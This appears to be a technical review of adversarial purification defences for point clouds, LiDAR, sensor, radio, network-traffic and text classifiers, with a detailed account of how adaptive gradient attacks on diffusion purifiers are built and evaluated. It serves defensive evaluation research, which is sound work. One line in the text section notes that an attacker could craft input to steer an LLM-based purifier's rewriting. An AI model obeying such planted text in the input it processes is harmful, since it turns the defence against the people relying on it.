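The fastest recent purifiers do not use diffusion. In *APC*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on pairs of clean and attacked clouds to predict a correction for each point. The network cleans an object in a single pass of 0.002 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for IF-Defense in the same test. With PointNet, its accuracy averaged 84.7% over eleven attacks, compared with 80.6% for IF-Defense.

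APC was trained on three of those attacks, and part of its lead depends on training it with the classifier it will protect. When Jung and colleagues trained it with PointNet++ or DGCNN and then used it to protect PointNet, it averaged 77.2%, worse than IF-Defense. APC is also a small network with no randomness, so an attacker who had a copy could easily compute gradients through it, but the attacks in the paper targeted the classifiers.

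On ScanObjectNN, a collection of real scanned objects with noise and missing parts, the generative purifier IF-Defense cut PointNet's accuracy on unattacked scans from 80.4% to 43.3%. Partial scans don't fit IF-Defense's learned model of whole objects well. Diffusion purifiers trained on computer-designed objects may have the same problem, but the published tests of PointDP, PCLD and Ada3Diff used only such objects.

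### One defence, five different scores

In *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to compare point-cloud defences under the same conditions. They computed eleven attacks on a substitute PointNet and tested the attacked point clouds on eight classifiers, which the attacker knew nothing about. Attacks that shifted points had an L-infinity limit of 0.16. The others added 100 points or dropped 200.

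Average accuracy was 67.1% with no defence, 75.2% with outlier removal, 78.4% with IF-Defense and 79.4% with adversarial training on a mixture of attacks. Combining all three methods raised it to 83.5%. The benchmark didn't include a diffusion purifier, although PointDP and Ada3Diff had both appeared the year before.

The benchmark is of limited use, partly because most of the transferred attacks were weak. That is why the undefended classifiers did so well. For four of the eight classifiers, the leaderboard also lists identical accuracies, to two decimals, for IF-Defense and mixed adversarial training under both kNN and AdvPC. Some rows were probably copied by mistake, so the one-point gap between those two defences means little.

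Nearly every study includes IF-Defense, so it is a convenient check on whether results from different papers are comparable. The table shows its accuracy in per cent under what each team calls PGD. For Sun and colleagues, the table uses the version of IF-Defense that Ji and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also ran.

| Study | L-infinity budget | PointNet | DGCNN | CurveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
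| Sun and colleagues | 0.05 | 66.4 | 52.9 | 45.3 |
| Ji and colleagues | 0.16, transferred | 44.9 | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| Gülşen and colleagues | not given | 79.4 | 71.4 | 66.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.18 | 86.9 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| Jung and colleagues | not given | 83.8 | 85.6 | – |

The scores for CurveNet differ by 38 points, and the largest budget goes with the highest accuracy. The budget evidently matters less than how the attack uses it. Sun and colleagues ran 200 steps, while Zhang and colleagues ran 50 and used a max-margin loss. An attack with that loss commonly stops once the classifier is wrong, which would leave the cloud just across the decision boundary and easy to return to the correct side. Ada3Diff's 87.6% under PGD therefore can't be compared with PointDP's 74.8% on the same classifier.

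### Driving scenes

LiDAR scanners measure distance with laser pulses and produce point clouds of whole streets, which a self-driving car has to process many times a second. These clouds do have a natural order, because each point belongs to a particular laser beam and angle. Software can therefore lay out a scan as a "range image", where each pixel holds a distance and neighbouring pixels are neighbouring measurements, as in a photograph.

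*Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) uses this layout to protect a network that labels every point as road, car, person and so on. Its purifier alternates five times between two operations. The first keeps the image close to the input and smooth along each row, and the second applies a small denoising network. The denoising network has about 50,000 parameters, compared with four million in the labelling network.

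The metric was intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. On SemanticPOSS, a set of campus scans, the medium-strength attack cut the average IoU from 0.527 to 0.365, and the purifier raised it to 0.460. A generative adversarial purifier with five million parameters reached 0.445. Attacking the range image did about twice as much damage as attacking the 3D points, because some of the 3D change disappears when the software converts the points to pixels. Again, the attack targeted only the labelling network.

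They also ran the purifier on a test car with a 16-beam scanner. That drive had no human labels, so they scored each output against the network's own predictions on clean scans, which measures consistency more than correctness.

Gkillas and colleagues cite two diffusion purifiers for LiDAR object detection, both from work led by M. Cai. The first, from 2024, targets ordinary sensor corruption, and the second, LiDAR-SPD from 2025, targets adversarial attacks. Gkillas and colleagues consider that such models need too much computation for a car's computer, but they didn't run either one.

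Attacks on real scanners would also differ from small shifts in point positions. *ATLAS* (2026) uses Waymo driving recordings to simulate an attacker who interferes with the sensor to inject false points or remove real ones. A purifier that only moves points is poorly suited to such attacks. If the injected points form a convincing car, they already fit a model of clean scenes, so a denoiser would tend to leave them in place.

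### Certificates

Randomised smoothing, which AudioPure's developers used for spoken digits, also works on point clouds, with the noise added to the coordinates. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) reports that a smoothed PointNet kept 88% accuracy on ModelNet40 with noise of 0.05. With noise of up to 0.25, the method certified predictions against L2 changes of up to about 0.8, whatever order the points are listed in.

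According to *PointCert* (2023), this kind of smoothing covers only moved points. *PointGuard* (2021) handles added and deleted points by classifying many small random samples of the cloud and taking a vote, which works because few samples contain any altered points.

A diffusion model could help certify robustness to moved points, as DiffWave did for spoken digits. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) reports the same approach for images, using models that others had already trained. Sun and colleagues wrote in PointDP's abstract that certified results would follow "in the near future", but PointDP, PCLD and Ada3Diff contain none.

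PointDP would need to be changed to give a valid certificate. The guarantee holds only if every step after the noise is added depends on the noisy copy alone, but PointDP's encoder reads the cloud before the noise is added. Ada3Diff has a similar problem because it sets the noise level by inspecting the original input. A purifier with a fixed noise level and no shape code, such as Zhang and colleagues' DiffPure-3D, would meet this condition more easily.

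The achievable radius would still be small. If the schedule is the one assumed earlier, PointDP's ten steps add noise of about 0.11. Even if 99.9% of the votes agreed, the certified radius would be about 0.34, while PointDP's tests use an L2 budget of 1.25. Covering that budget would take noise of about 0.40, which means running roughly 35 of the 200 steps. Noise that strong typically moves a point by 0.7, a third of the width of the cube that holds the object.

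## Can other kinds of data be purified this way?

Streams of numerical measurements, such as voltages on a power grid, can be purified this way. Tables of network traffic suit the method less well, and text needs a different kind of noise. Most of the experiments used attacks that did not take the purifier into account, so they are better evidence that a purifier can handle the data than that it would stop a determined attacker.

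### What the data must allow

Purification adds Gaussian noise, so the values have to be numbers that still make sense after a small shift. A voltage reading that changes by 1% is still a plausible voltage. A word isn't a number, and a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a program calls a certain function, has no valid values between yes and no.

The defender also needs a network that has learned what clean data look like. It must be able to remove noise at the levels the purifier uses, but it doesn't have to generate convincing samples from scratch.

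As with images, noise strong enough to disturb the attack must leave the label recoverable, or the result is a purification error. Some data must also obey rules. For example, a furnace can't cool by 50 degrees in a hundredth of a second, and a network connection can't use two protocols at once.

### Power-grid readings

Phasor measurement units are sensors that report the voltage, frequency and power at points on a transmission grid 30 times a second. In *Adversarial Purification for Data-Driven Power System Event Classifiers with Diffusion Models*, Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues (2023) built a purifier for a neural network that classifies these readings as normal operation or one of three kinds of disturbance. Each input contains 12 seconds of readings for four measurements from each of 41 sensors, or 59,040 numbers.

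Their main change was to shorten the process so that it could run live. The diffusion model has only 20 steps. The purifier adds noise up to step 4 and removes it in three deterministic jumps. They chose these settings on validation data separate from the test set.

The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which balances missed events against false ones, as a percentage. SVD is a simpler defence that keeps only the strongest patterns shared across the sensors.

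| Defence | No attack | FGSM (one step) | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 51.3 | 38.1 | 51.2 | 8.5 |
| Low-pass filter | 96.4 | 64.9 | 60.4 | 94.1 | 42.4 |
| SVD | 95.0 | 82.6 | 83.8 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Diffusion purifier | 96.1 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 95.0 | 91.4 |

The purifier barely reduces performance on ordinary readings, although Cheng and colleagues had only 2,468 labelled windows and used 60% of them for training. They do not describe any attack computed through the purifier.

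The added noise is too small to hide the attack. Four steps of their schedule add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.08, while FGSM moves every value by 0.05. Over 59,040 values, the attack's L2 norm is about 150 times the noise's standard deviation, compared with ten times for images. The denoiser must therefore remove the attack, and the SVD result suggests how. Sensors on one grid record much the same events, so a change that differs from sensor to sensor stands out. An attacker who knew this could look for a change that follows the shared patterns.

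Cheng and colleagues also prove that the distance between a clean window and its attacked copy keeps shrinking during purification if both receive the same noise. In the forward process, the distance shrinks only because the signal is scaled down by the same 0.3%. For the reverse process, the proof assumes that the denoiser treats the attacker's change as noise, up to a small error, which is most of what needed proving. In their measurements, the distance did fall, mainly at the start of the reverse process.

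Purification took 18 milliseconds per reading for 40 sensors and 34 for 160. A new reading arrives every 33 milliseconds, so the method is fast enough for the smaller grids but slightly too slow for the largest.

### Radio signals

Modulation is the way a transmitter encodes data in a radio wave, and spectrum monitors use neural networks to recognise a signal's modulation type. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a denoiser for this task on 24 modulation types. Each signal is a list of 1,024 pairs of numbers.

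They trained a small transformer on mixtures of signal and noise,

$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the clean signal, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean). The network learns to predict $x$. In use, it adds no noise at all. It receives the incoming signal with a fixed start time, which tells it how noisy to assume the signal is, and returns a cleaned signal in one pass. The table shows how accuracy, in per cent, depends on that start time.

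| Start time | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 37.7 | 43.6 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.4 |
| PGD, budget 0.1 | 39.0 | 42.9 | 45.0 | 42.3 | 37.9 |
| PGD, budget 0.2 | 36.7 | 39.8 | 38.6 | 37.1 | 34.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 iterations | 36.3 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

At 0.70, attacked and clean signals score about the same, so the denoiser causes all the damage there. The label is easily lost in this kind of data because some of the 24 types differ only in how finely they divide the wave's amplitude and phase, for instance into 64 or 256 combinations, and a little smoothing blurs one into the other. The "clean" signals also contain channel noise with a tenth of the signal's power, so the network has learned to reproduce noisy signals.

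Liu and colleagues chose a start time of 0.85 as a compromise between clean and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is then 70.0%, compared with roughly 63.5% with adversarial training, judging by the relative gain they report. Accuracy under PGD is at least a fifth higher in relative terms, and training took 1.2 hours on a graphics card instead of 14.7. They say they chose the start time without information about the attacks, but the robust accuracy they used to choose it comes from the same attacks they report.

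The paper describes no attack through the denoiser. This omission matters because accuracy at the 0.1 budget was higher under AutoAttack (46.7%) than under PGD (42.3%), although AutoAttack is normally stronger. An attack fitted closely to the bare classifier may be easier to disturb. The denoiser is also a single deterministic pass through a six-layer network, so an attacker with a copy could easily compute exact gradients.

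*APDMs*, a 2026 journal paper by Zhang, Ding and colleagues, proposes another diffusion purifier for the same task.

### Network traffic

An intrusion detector reads a table in which each row describes one connection by features such as its duration, protocol and number of bytes sent. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024) put a diffusion purifier in front of a detector that labels each row benign or malicious. The columns have no natural order or neighbours, so the researchers replaced the network used for images with a ten-layer fully connected one.

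The experiments used two public network-traffic datasets, UNSW-NB15 and the older NSL-KDD. In the main test, FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.03 cut the detector's accuracy from 86% to 2%. After purification with 44 of 1,000 diffusion steps, accuracy was 78% on attacked records and 80% on unattacked ones. Purification therefore undid most of the attack's effect but lowered accuracy on unattacked records by six points.

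The next table shows the best accuracy, in per cent, that they found against each of five attacks. JSMA changes a few features by larger amounts.

| Attack | UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81.3 | 80.4 |
| JSMA | 80.2 | 79.8 |
| BIM | 78.2 | 78.4 |
| FGSM | 77.9 | 78.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 73.9 | 75.8 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because Merzouk and colleagues chose the best step for each attack using results on the attacked test records. On UNSW-NB15, the best step was 17 for Carlini–Wagner and about 46 for FGSM. All five attacks were generated without taking the purifier into account.

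The most original part of the study concerns the noise schedule. Merzouk and colleagues report that the best total noise variance is about 0.03 whether the model has 100 steps or 1,000, close to the attack budget (also 0.03). I doubt this match means anything, because variance is a squared quantity and the budget isn't, so rescaling the data would break it. The standard deviation of the noise is the fairer comparison, and it was four to six times the budget, similar to DiffPure on images. The four "close" optimal variances also range from 0.012 to 0.036.

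Their own best schedule also breaks the rule. It adds a variance of 0.0001 at every step and reached 81% on UNSW-NB15 after 43 steps, when the total variance was only 0.0043, a seventh of the supposed optimum. Even after all 1,000 steps, the data is still far from pure noise, so the model could never generate a record from scratch. The schedule probably does well because the model trains only on light noise, which is the only kind the purifier uses.

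Merzouk and colleagues didn't check whether purified records still describe possible connections. Since these records are used only by the detector, this matters less than whether the attacker's records are possible, because the attacker has to send real packets. The experiments let the attacker shift every feature by up to 0.03, which Merzouk and colleagues call the worst case. A real attacker can't change a connection's protocol by 3%, so in that respect the experiments give the attacker too much freedom. But a real attacker can pad a message or slow it down by far more than 3% of the normal range. The good result against JSMA suggests that purification can cope with a few larger changes, though those records needn't have been valid traffic either.

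The purifier also has to run its network dozens of times per record, and the study reports no timings. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a survey published two years later, still describes purification as a potential direction for the field.

### Building the rules into the denoiser

*A Physics-Aware Latent Diffusion Framework for Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows one way to keep a purifier's output valid. The purifier protects a network that reads nine sensors on a hot-forming line in a steel plant and decides whether each steel bar is good or defective. The line has a "digital twin", a simple simulation that runs alongside it and estimates what the sensors should read.

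The purifier works on a compressed version of six seconds of sensor data. After the denoising step, it decodes the result, adds up how badly the signal breaks a list of physical rules, and nudges the compressed data $z$ in the direction that reduces this penalty:

$$z \leftarrow z - \lambda\,\nabla_z L_{\text{phys}},$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$. One rule keeps the bar's surface temperature after heating between 1,050 and 1,300 °C, and another stops it changing by more than 1 °C in a hundredth of a second. The attacker may move each reading by 1% to 3% of its range, which is at least 2.5 °C here. An attack that flips up and down from one reading to the next therefore breaks the second rule, and the nudge pushes it back.

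| Defence | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy, attacked (%) | Good bars rejected under attack (%) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 61.0 | 9.6 | 32 |
| Filtering and clipping | 92.9 | 68.4 | 7.1 | 36 |
| Diffusion without the rules | 92.1 | 73.2 | 6.0 | 148 |
| Diffusion with the rules | 92.8 | 81.5 | 4.2 | 193 |

The rules add more than eight points under attack, and 193 milliseconds is negligible on a line that finishes a bar every 45 seconds. But the columns are inconsistent if the accuracy figures are plain accuracy. About 91% of the bars are good, so if the undefended network rejects 9.6% of those, it still gets at least 82% of all bars right, not 61%. The figures would make sense if accuracy were averaged over the two classes, so that the rare defective bars counted as much as the good ones.

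The twin may also give the attacker a second target, much like the shape code in PointDP. The twin takes line speed, water pressure and water flow as inputs, all of which are among the nine signals the attacker can alter.

This is one of the few studies outside speech and images with any adaptive test. The test used BPDA, averaged over five runs, and robust accuracy fell by about 4.5% at the largest budget. However, the published algorithm draws no random noise, so the five runs would have been identical. It should also be possible to compute an exact gradient, because the method already computes gradients through its decoder. *ADS Guard*, a purifier for sensors that detect whether a room is occupied, was tested against attacks on the purifier and classifier together, but it is an ordinary encoder and decoder trained on adversarial examples, not a diffusion model.

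### Text

Words are discrete, with no word a tenth of the way from "good" to "awful", so a purifier can't add a little Gaussian noise to a sentence. Attackers face the same limit, so they swap a few words for synonyms or misspell them. Their budget is a cap on the number of words changed or on how far the meaning shifts.

The oldest workaround uses blanks instead of noise. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a defence that repeatedly masks random words, or inserts extra masks, and has BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, restore the text. *MaskPure* (2024) sets out the procedure explicitly: the defence copies the text, masks a share of the words in each copy, refills them, classifies every copy and combines the answers.

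Masking behaves differently from Gaussian noise. Noise weakens every part of an attack slightly, while a mask removes a changed word completely or leaves it untouched. If the attacker changed $k$ words and the purifier masks each word with probability $m$, the chance that it masks all of them is $m^k$, and the chance that it masks at least one is

$$1-(1-m)^k .$$

If an attack changes five words and each copy masks 30% of the words, a copy has a 0.2% chance of masking all five changes and an 83% chance of masking at least one. Masking only some of them can be enough, because word-swapping attacks often stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, so undoing a few changes may correct it.

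Purifying text can also change its label. Masking the last word of "the film was dreadful" removes the reviewer's opinion, and "wonderful" could replace it just as fluently. Voting over many copies helps much more in a long review that repeats its opinion than in a single sentence.

The other main workaround adds noise where the data are continuous. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), DiffuseDef sits between the encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and the classifier that uses them. It adds Gaussian noise to those numbers, denoises them with a diffusion model and combines several results. This is the closest text counterpart of DiffPure. But the encoder processes the attacked words before purification starts, so their effect may already be large. Each encoder presumably also needs its own denoiser, as with PCLD's purifiers inside point-cloud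 classifiers.

The survey reports that masking and refilling improved accuracy on news and review data under three standard attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug). It also reports that DiffuseDef achieved the best robust accuracy of its time under common black-box and white-box attacks. It treats masking as a one-step method related to discrete diffusion, in which a model generates text by filling in blanks over many steps.

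*Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) prompts a large language model to rewrite the text without the attack, and adds no noise. This suits text because a language model captures more about clean text than any purpose-built purifier. Its weakness is that the input becomes part of the prompt, so an attacker could try to write text that influences the rewriting.

### Heart recordings and video

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a continuous signal, so it easily meets the first condition. *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a diffusion model that has learned what a normal recording looks like, but uses it to measure how noisy a recording is. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification* addresses attacks by changing the classifier. If the two ideas were combined, a purifier trained only on normal recordings could make the serious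 mistake of smoothing an arrhythmia into a healthy beat. Its training data would also need to include the diseases the classifier looks for.

Video is a series of images, so the obstacle to purifying it is mostly speed. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) reports purifying an ImageNet image in 0.1 seconds and suggests video as a use. At that rate, purifying a 30-frame-per-second video frame by frame would take about three times as long as the video lasts.

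## Were the defences tested against attackers who knew about them?

Most developers of purifiers for sound and point clouds attacked the model only without its purifier, so their results don't show how well the defences work against an attacker who knows about them. The developers of AudioPure and PointDP attacked the model and purifier together. But both teams computed gradients with the adjoint method, which overstated the robustness of an image purifier by more than 20 percentage points, so their figures may also be too high.

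### How to attack a purifier

A random purifier can lead to the right label on one run and the wrong one on the next, so the attacker is trying to lower a probability. If $P_r$ is the purifier with random draw $r$, $F$ is the classifier and $y$ is the right label, the chance that the system labels an input $x'$ correctly is

$$a(x') = \Pr_r\big[F(P_r(x')) = y\big].$$

The attacker wants the $x'$ within the budget that makes $a(x')$ as small as possible. A thorough attack works like this:

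1. It purifies the current input several times with different noise and stores the state after each denoising step.
2. For each run, it starts from the classifier's error and works back through the denoising steps one at a time. It loads the stored state, reruns that step, computes the derivative and passes the gradient on to the step before.
3. It averages the gradients over the runs (EOT), moves the input a little way and brings it back within the budget.
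4. It repeats all this until further rounds no longer lower the accuracy.

Gradient checkpointing solves the memory problem by rerunning the denoising steps one at a time instead of storing them all. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB when they stored everything. With checkpointing, *DiffAttack* reports nearly constant memory use for up to 1,000 steps. *ADBM* (2024) combines checkpointing with PGD and many EOT runs, and describes this as a simple, effective attack.

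Checkpointing doesn't save time, though. With Lee and Kim's settings of 200 attack rounds and 20 runs per round, attacking a purifier with 100 denoising steps takes 400,000 network evaluations per image. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a purifier with only nine steps that ran for two days on two data-centre GPUs, with each GPU processing 16 images a day. This is why evaluations of purifiers often use only a few hundred inputs.

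### The adjoint method and its errors

Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem in a different way, and Wu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues adopted their solution for AudioPure and PointDP. The adjoint method treats denoising as a continuous process, $dx = f(x)\,ds + g\,dw$, where $f$ includes the network's correction and $g\,dw$ is fresh noise. The attacker keeps only the purified output and solves a second equation backwards from there. It reconstructs the earlier states and updates the gradient $v$ of the classifier's error along the way:

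$$\frac{dv}{ds} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} v .$$

The noise doesn't appear in this equation because it is added independently of $x$. In theory the result is exact, but a computer has to take steps of finite size. Suppose one denoising step is

$$x_{k-1} = x_k + f(x_k) + g_k z_k .$$

A simple solver that starts from $x_{k-1}$ and replays the step with the same noise gets

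$$\tilde x_k = x_{k-1} - f(x_{k-1}) - g_k z_k = x_k + f(x_k) - f(x_{k-1}).$$

So it recovers the original state only if the network's correction is the same at both ends of the step, which is nearly true when steps are tiny. With larger steps, the attacker computes derivatives at states the purifier never visited, and the error carries over to the next step.

Lee and Kim compared adjoint and exact gradients on SODEF, a purifier that isn't a diffusion model and for which they could compute both. Without SODEF, the classifier kept 53.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With SODEF, it kept 57.76% when the attacker used adjoint gradients but only 49.28% when the attacker used exact ones, so the adjoint method made a harmful defence look helpful.

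Exact gradients for DiffPure needed too much memory, so the attack used gradients from a shortened version of the purifier, which removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. The resulting images were then tested on the full purifier. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened version, so the lower figure is not strictly a full-gradient result either. The paper recommends using PGD with EOT, backpropagating through the real process where memory allows, and otherwise using the shortened process rather than the adjoint method.

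Under the same attack, an adversarially trained model of the same architecture kept 66.01% accuracy, about 19 points more than DiffPure, although DiffPure's published results had put it ahead of adversarial training.

### What better attacks did to image purifiers

The table shows how DiffPure's robust accuracy (in per cent) on CIFAR-10 depends on the evaluation. All the attacks use an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The last two rows use a larger classifier than most of the others.

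| Evaluation | Gradients | The attack succeeds if the label is wrong on | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | one run | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | one run | 46.84 |
| *DiffAttack* | Checkpointing, with an extra loss | one run | 46.88 |
| *DiffBreak* | Corrected checkpointing | one run | 48.05 |
| *DiffBreak* | Corrected checkpointing | any of 20 runs | 30.86 |
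| *DiffBreak* | Corrected checkpointing | any of 10 runs | 17.19 |
| *DiffBreak* | Corrected checkpointing | most of 10 runs | 39.45 |

The extra loss in *DiffAttack* pushes the partly denoised images away from the noised images at the same noise level. This gives the attacker a signal in the middle of the long denoising chain, where the classifier's gradient may have faded. The attack cut the accuracy of a DiffPure-protected ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 40.93% to 28.13%.

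The last four rows come from *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), which identified mistakes in earlier attack code meant to compute exact gradients. Some of the code averaged over too few runs. In some, rounding in a common software library probably gave the denoiser slightly different step numbers in the backward pass than in the forward pass. For purifiers that use the original input to guide denoising, earlier code left out the gradient through that guidance.

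The last mistake can greatly inflate measured robustness. MimicDiffusion generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so nearly all the useful gradient runs through the guidance. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. When the missing gradients were restored, the system classified only 2.73% of images correctly on all 128 runs, and a majority vote classified 25.78% correctly.

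Part of the drop in the table comes from stricter counting. An image that the system labels correctly 93% of the time has only a 48% chance of being labelled correctly in all ten runs, even if the attacker does nothing further to it. Better gradients also lower the result when the counting stays the same. An earlier evaluation with ten runs had put DiffPure at 36.91%, compared with 17.19% after the corrections.

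Researchers disagree about whether attackers need anything beyond correct gradients. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging over all random draws produces ineffective gradients, and that an attacker should concentrate on the vulnerable draws. Kassis and colleagues rebuilt that attack with their own gradients and found that it beat the plain attack on DiffPure by only 1.17 percentage points under majority voting, or three images out of 256. On another purifier, GDMP, it did worse than the plain attack.

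They also prove a theorem that an attacker who follows the full gradient is in effect retraining the denoiser to produce misleading images. "Retraining" is loose here, because the denoiser's weights stay fixed and the attacker changes its output only by changing its input. The theorem explains why a denoiser can itself be a target, but only the experiments show how easily such attacks succeed.

BPDA, which treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, is a poor substitute for the full gradient. DiffPure with majority voting kept 72.27% accuracy under BPDA, but only 39.45% under an attack using the corrected gradients. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA works well against blurring and JPEG compression because they barely change a picture, whereas diffusion purifiers considerably change even clean pictures.

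Testing with BPDA can also fail to show which version of a purifier is weaker. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without guidance and with two kinds of guidance that keep the result similar to the input. Under BPDA, robust accuracy was between 74% and 76% for all three. Under PGD with EOT, it was 38.44% without guidance, but 24.06% and 6.88% with the two kinds of guidance, which steer the result towards the attacked input.

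### Smooth changes that survive the noise

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that isn't bound by the usual perturbation budget. It passes the image through a series of filters that average neighbouring pixels. Each pixel has its own filter, and the attacker tunes the filters to cause errors while keeping a measure of visual difference below a fixed threshold. The resulting changes are smooth, so random noise masks them less easily than changes that vary from pixel to pixel.

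DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers under the same kind of attack and 90.10% for the defence it proposes. The 90.10% figure comes from the defence's own developers, as did DiffPure's earlier figure of 70.64%.

These results are all on images. Kassis and colleagues expect the same weakness in speech purifiers, because their argument about gradients doesn't depend on the type of data, but they leave the experiments to others. The smooth attack would need different filters for sound.

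Image defences have kept improving too. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, about two points above the previous record. Their purifier takes fewer than 38 steps, so an attacker can compute full gradients directly. But Lee and Kim found AutoAttack weaker than PGD with EOT against DiffPure, whose accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT.

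### What each team attacked

The next table sets out how the main purifiers for sound and point clouds were attacked in published tests.

| Defence | Target of the attack | Gradients through the purifier | Averaging over noise | Attack | Inputs attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioPure, spoken digits | Purifier and classifier | Adjoint | In a separate test | PGD, 10–150 steps | Not stated |
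| PointDP | Purifier and classifier | Adjoint, labelled "BPDA" | With AutoAttack | PGD and others, 200 steps | 128 objects |
| PnP-Diff and one-step AudioPure, speaker verification | Purifier and verifier | Yes | None reported | MI-FGSM, 50 steps | 4,000 trials |
| DAP | Verifier alone | None | None | PGD and BIM, 10–100 steps | 1,000 pairs |
| Purifier of Kühne and colleagues | Recogniser alone | None | None | Carlini–Wagner | 900 sentences |
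| WavePurifier | Recogniser alone | None | None | Carlini–Wagner and two others | 300 recordings |
| PCLD | Classifier alone | None | None | PGD and five others | ModelNet40 objects |

The last four rows are results against attackers who didn't know about the defence. Ada3Diff and the steel-plant purifier are intermediate cases, because their developers attacked the purifier but used BPDA.

Kühne and colleagues tested the purifier on 900 sentences, which is enough to estimate fairly precisely how well it copes with an attacker who ignores it, but the results can't be used to estimate how well it copes with any other kind of attacker.

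### How far to trust AudioPure's test

Wu and colleagues designed a serious test, using enough PGD steps for accuracy to level off and trying several numbers of EOT runs. They say that taking the noise schedule directly from DiffWave's list makes the gradients more accurate. The forward process causes no trouble for the gradients, because it only multiplies the input by a constant (about 0.9997 with three steps) and adds noise.

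The adjoint gradients may be inaccurate for the reverse process, in which DiffWave's noise falls from a standard deviation of 0.0245 to 0.0173, then to 0.0100, and then to zero. Each step removes a large share of the remaining noise, so the network's correction may change a lot between the start and end of a step, and the adjoint method is inaccurate when that happens. But with only three steps, errors have little room to build up. The paper doesn't compare adjoint gradients with exact ones, so the size of the error is unknown.

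AudioPure needed the adjoint method less than DiffPure did. Other researchers have backpropagated directly through image purifiers with nine or more steps, and checkpointing would reduce the memory needed to that of a single step. The computing time would be substantial but manageable. Lee and Kim's settings would require 12,000 network evaluations per clip. At the speed Wu and colleagues measured, about 0.23 seconds per denoising step, the forward passes alone would take 46 minutes. Attacking 100 clips might take one consumer graphics card a week or two, or less if it processed several runs at once.

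The usual warning sign of gradient obfuscation is that attacks without gradients work better than gradient attacks. AudioPure doesn't show this sign, since FAKEBOB, which uses the system's scores, left 86% accuracy and the gradient attack left 84%. But DiffPure didn't show it either. In the tests that *DiffAttack* reports, two query-based attacks left DiffPure with about 83% accuracy and the adjoint attack left 70.64%, yet better gradients reduced its accuracy to 46.88%.

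If exact gradients lowered AudioPure's 84% accuracy by as much as they lowered DiffPure's, it would fall below the 71% that adversarial training kept on the same digits. Accuracy in the student re-run was 63%, which is consistent with such a drop but is weak evidence for it.

### What PointDP's own table shows

Sun and colleagues call their main adaptive attack "BPDA-PGD", but the formula they give is for the adjoint method. They justify using this method by saying that Nie and colleagues had shown that its gradients match the true ones well, but later work on images casts doubt on that claim.

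The table gives PointDP's accuracy in per cent under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.05. The PGD and AdvPC columns show attacks on the classifier alone. The other two show attacks on the whole system, and Nattack uses only the system's scores.

| Classifier | PGD, bare classifier | Adjoint attack, whole system | AdvPC, bare classifier | Nattack, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 78.1 | 77.1 | 69.7 | 75.2 |
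| PointNet++ | 80.6 | 78.6 | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| DGCNN | 80.3 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 74.4 |
| PCT | 77.2 | 76.1 | 79.4 | 78.0 |
| CurveNet | 74.8 | 73.9 | 72.6 | 76.1 |
| PointMLP | 79.8 | 77.7 | 75.2 | 78.9 |

Knowing about PointDP's purifier hardly helped the attacker. The adjoint attack lowered accuracy by only 0.9 to 2.1 points more than PGD on the bare classifier, and the difference was 0.8 to 1.7 points under L2 attacks. Either PointDP has almost no weakness that an informed attacker can exploit, or the gradients were poor.

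Some of the other columns suggest that the adjoint attack had poor gradients. AdvPC, which ignores the purifier, did more damage than the adjoint attack on five of the six classifiers. The difference was only 0.1 points on DGCNN, but on PointNet it was 7.4 points, and 9.8 under L2. An attacker who knows the whole system could reuse the AdvPC examples, so an adaptive attack that does worse than AdvPC has not found the system's weakest points.

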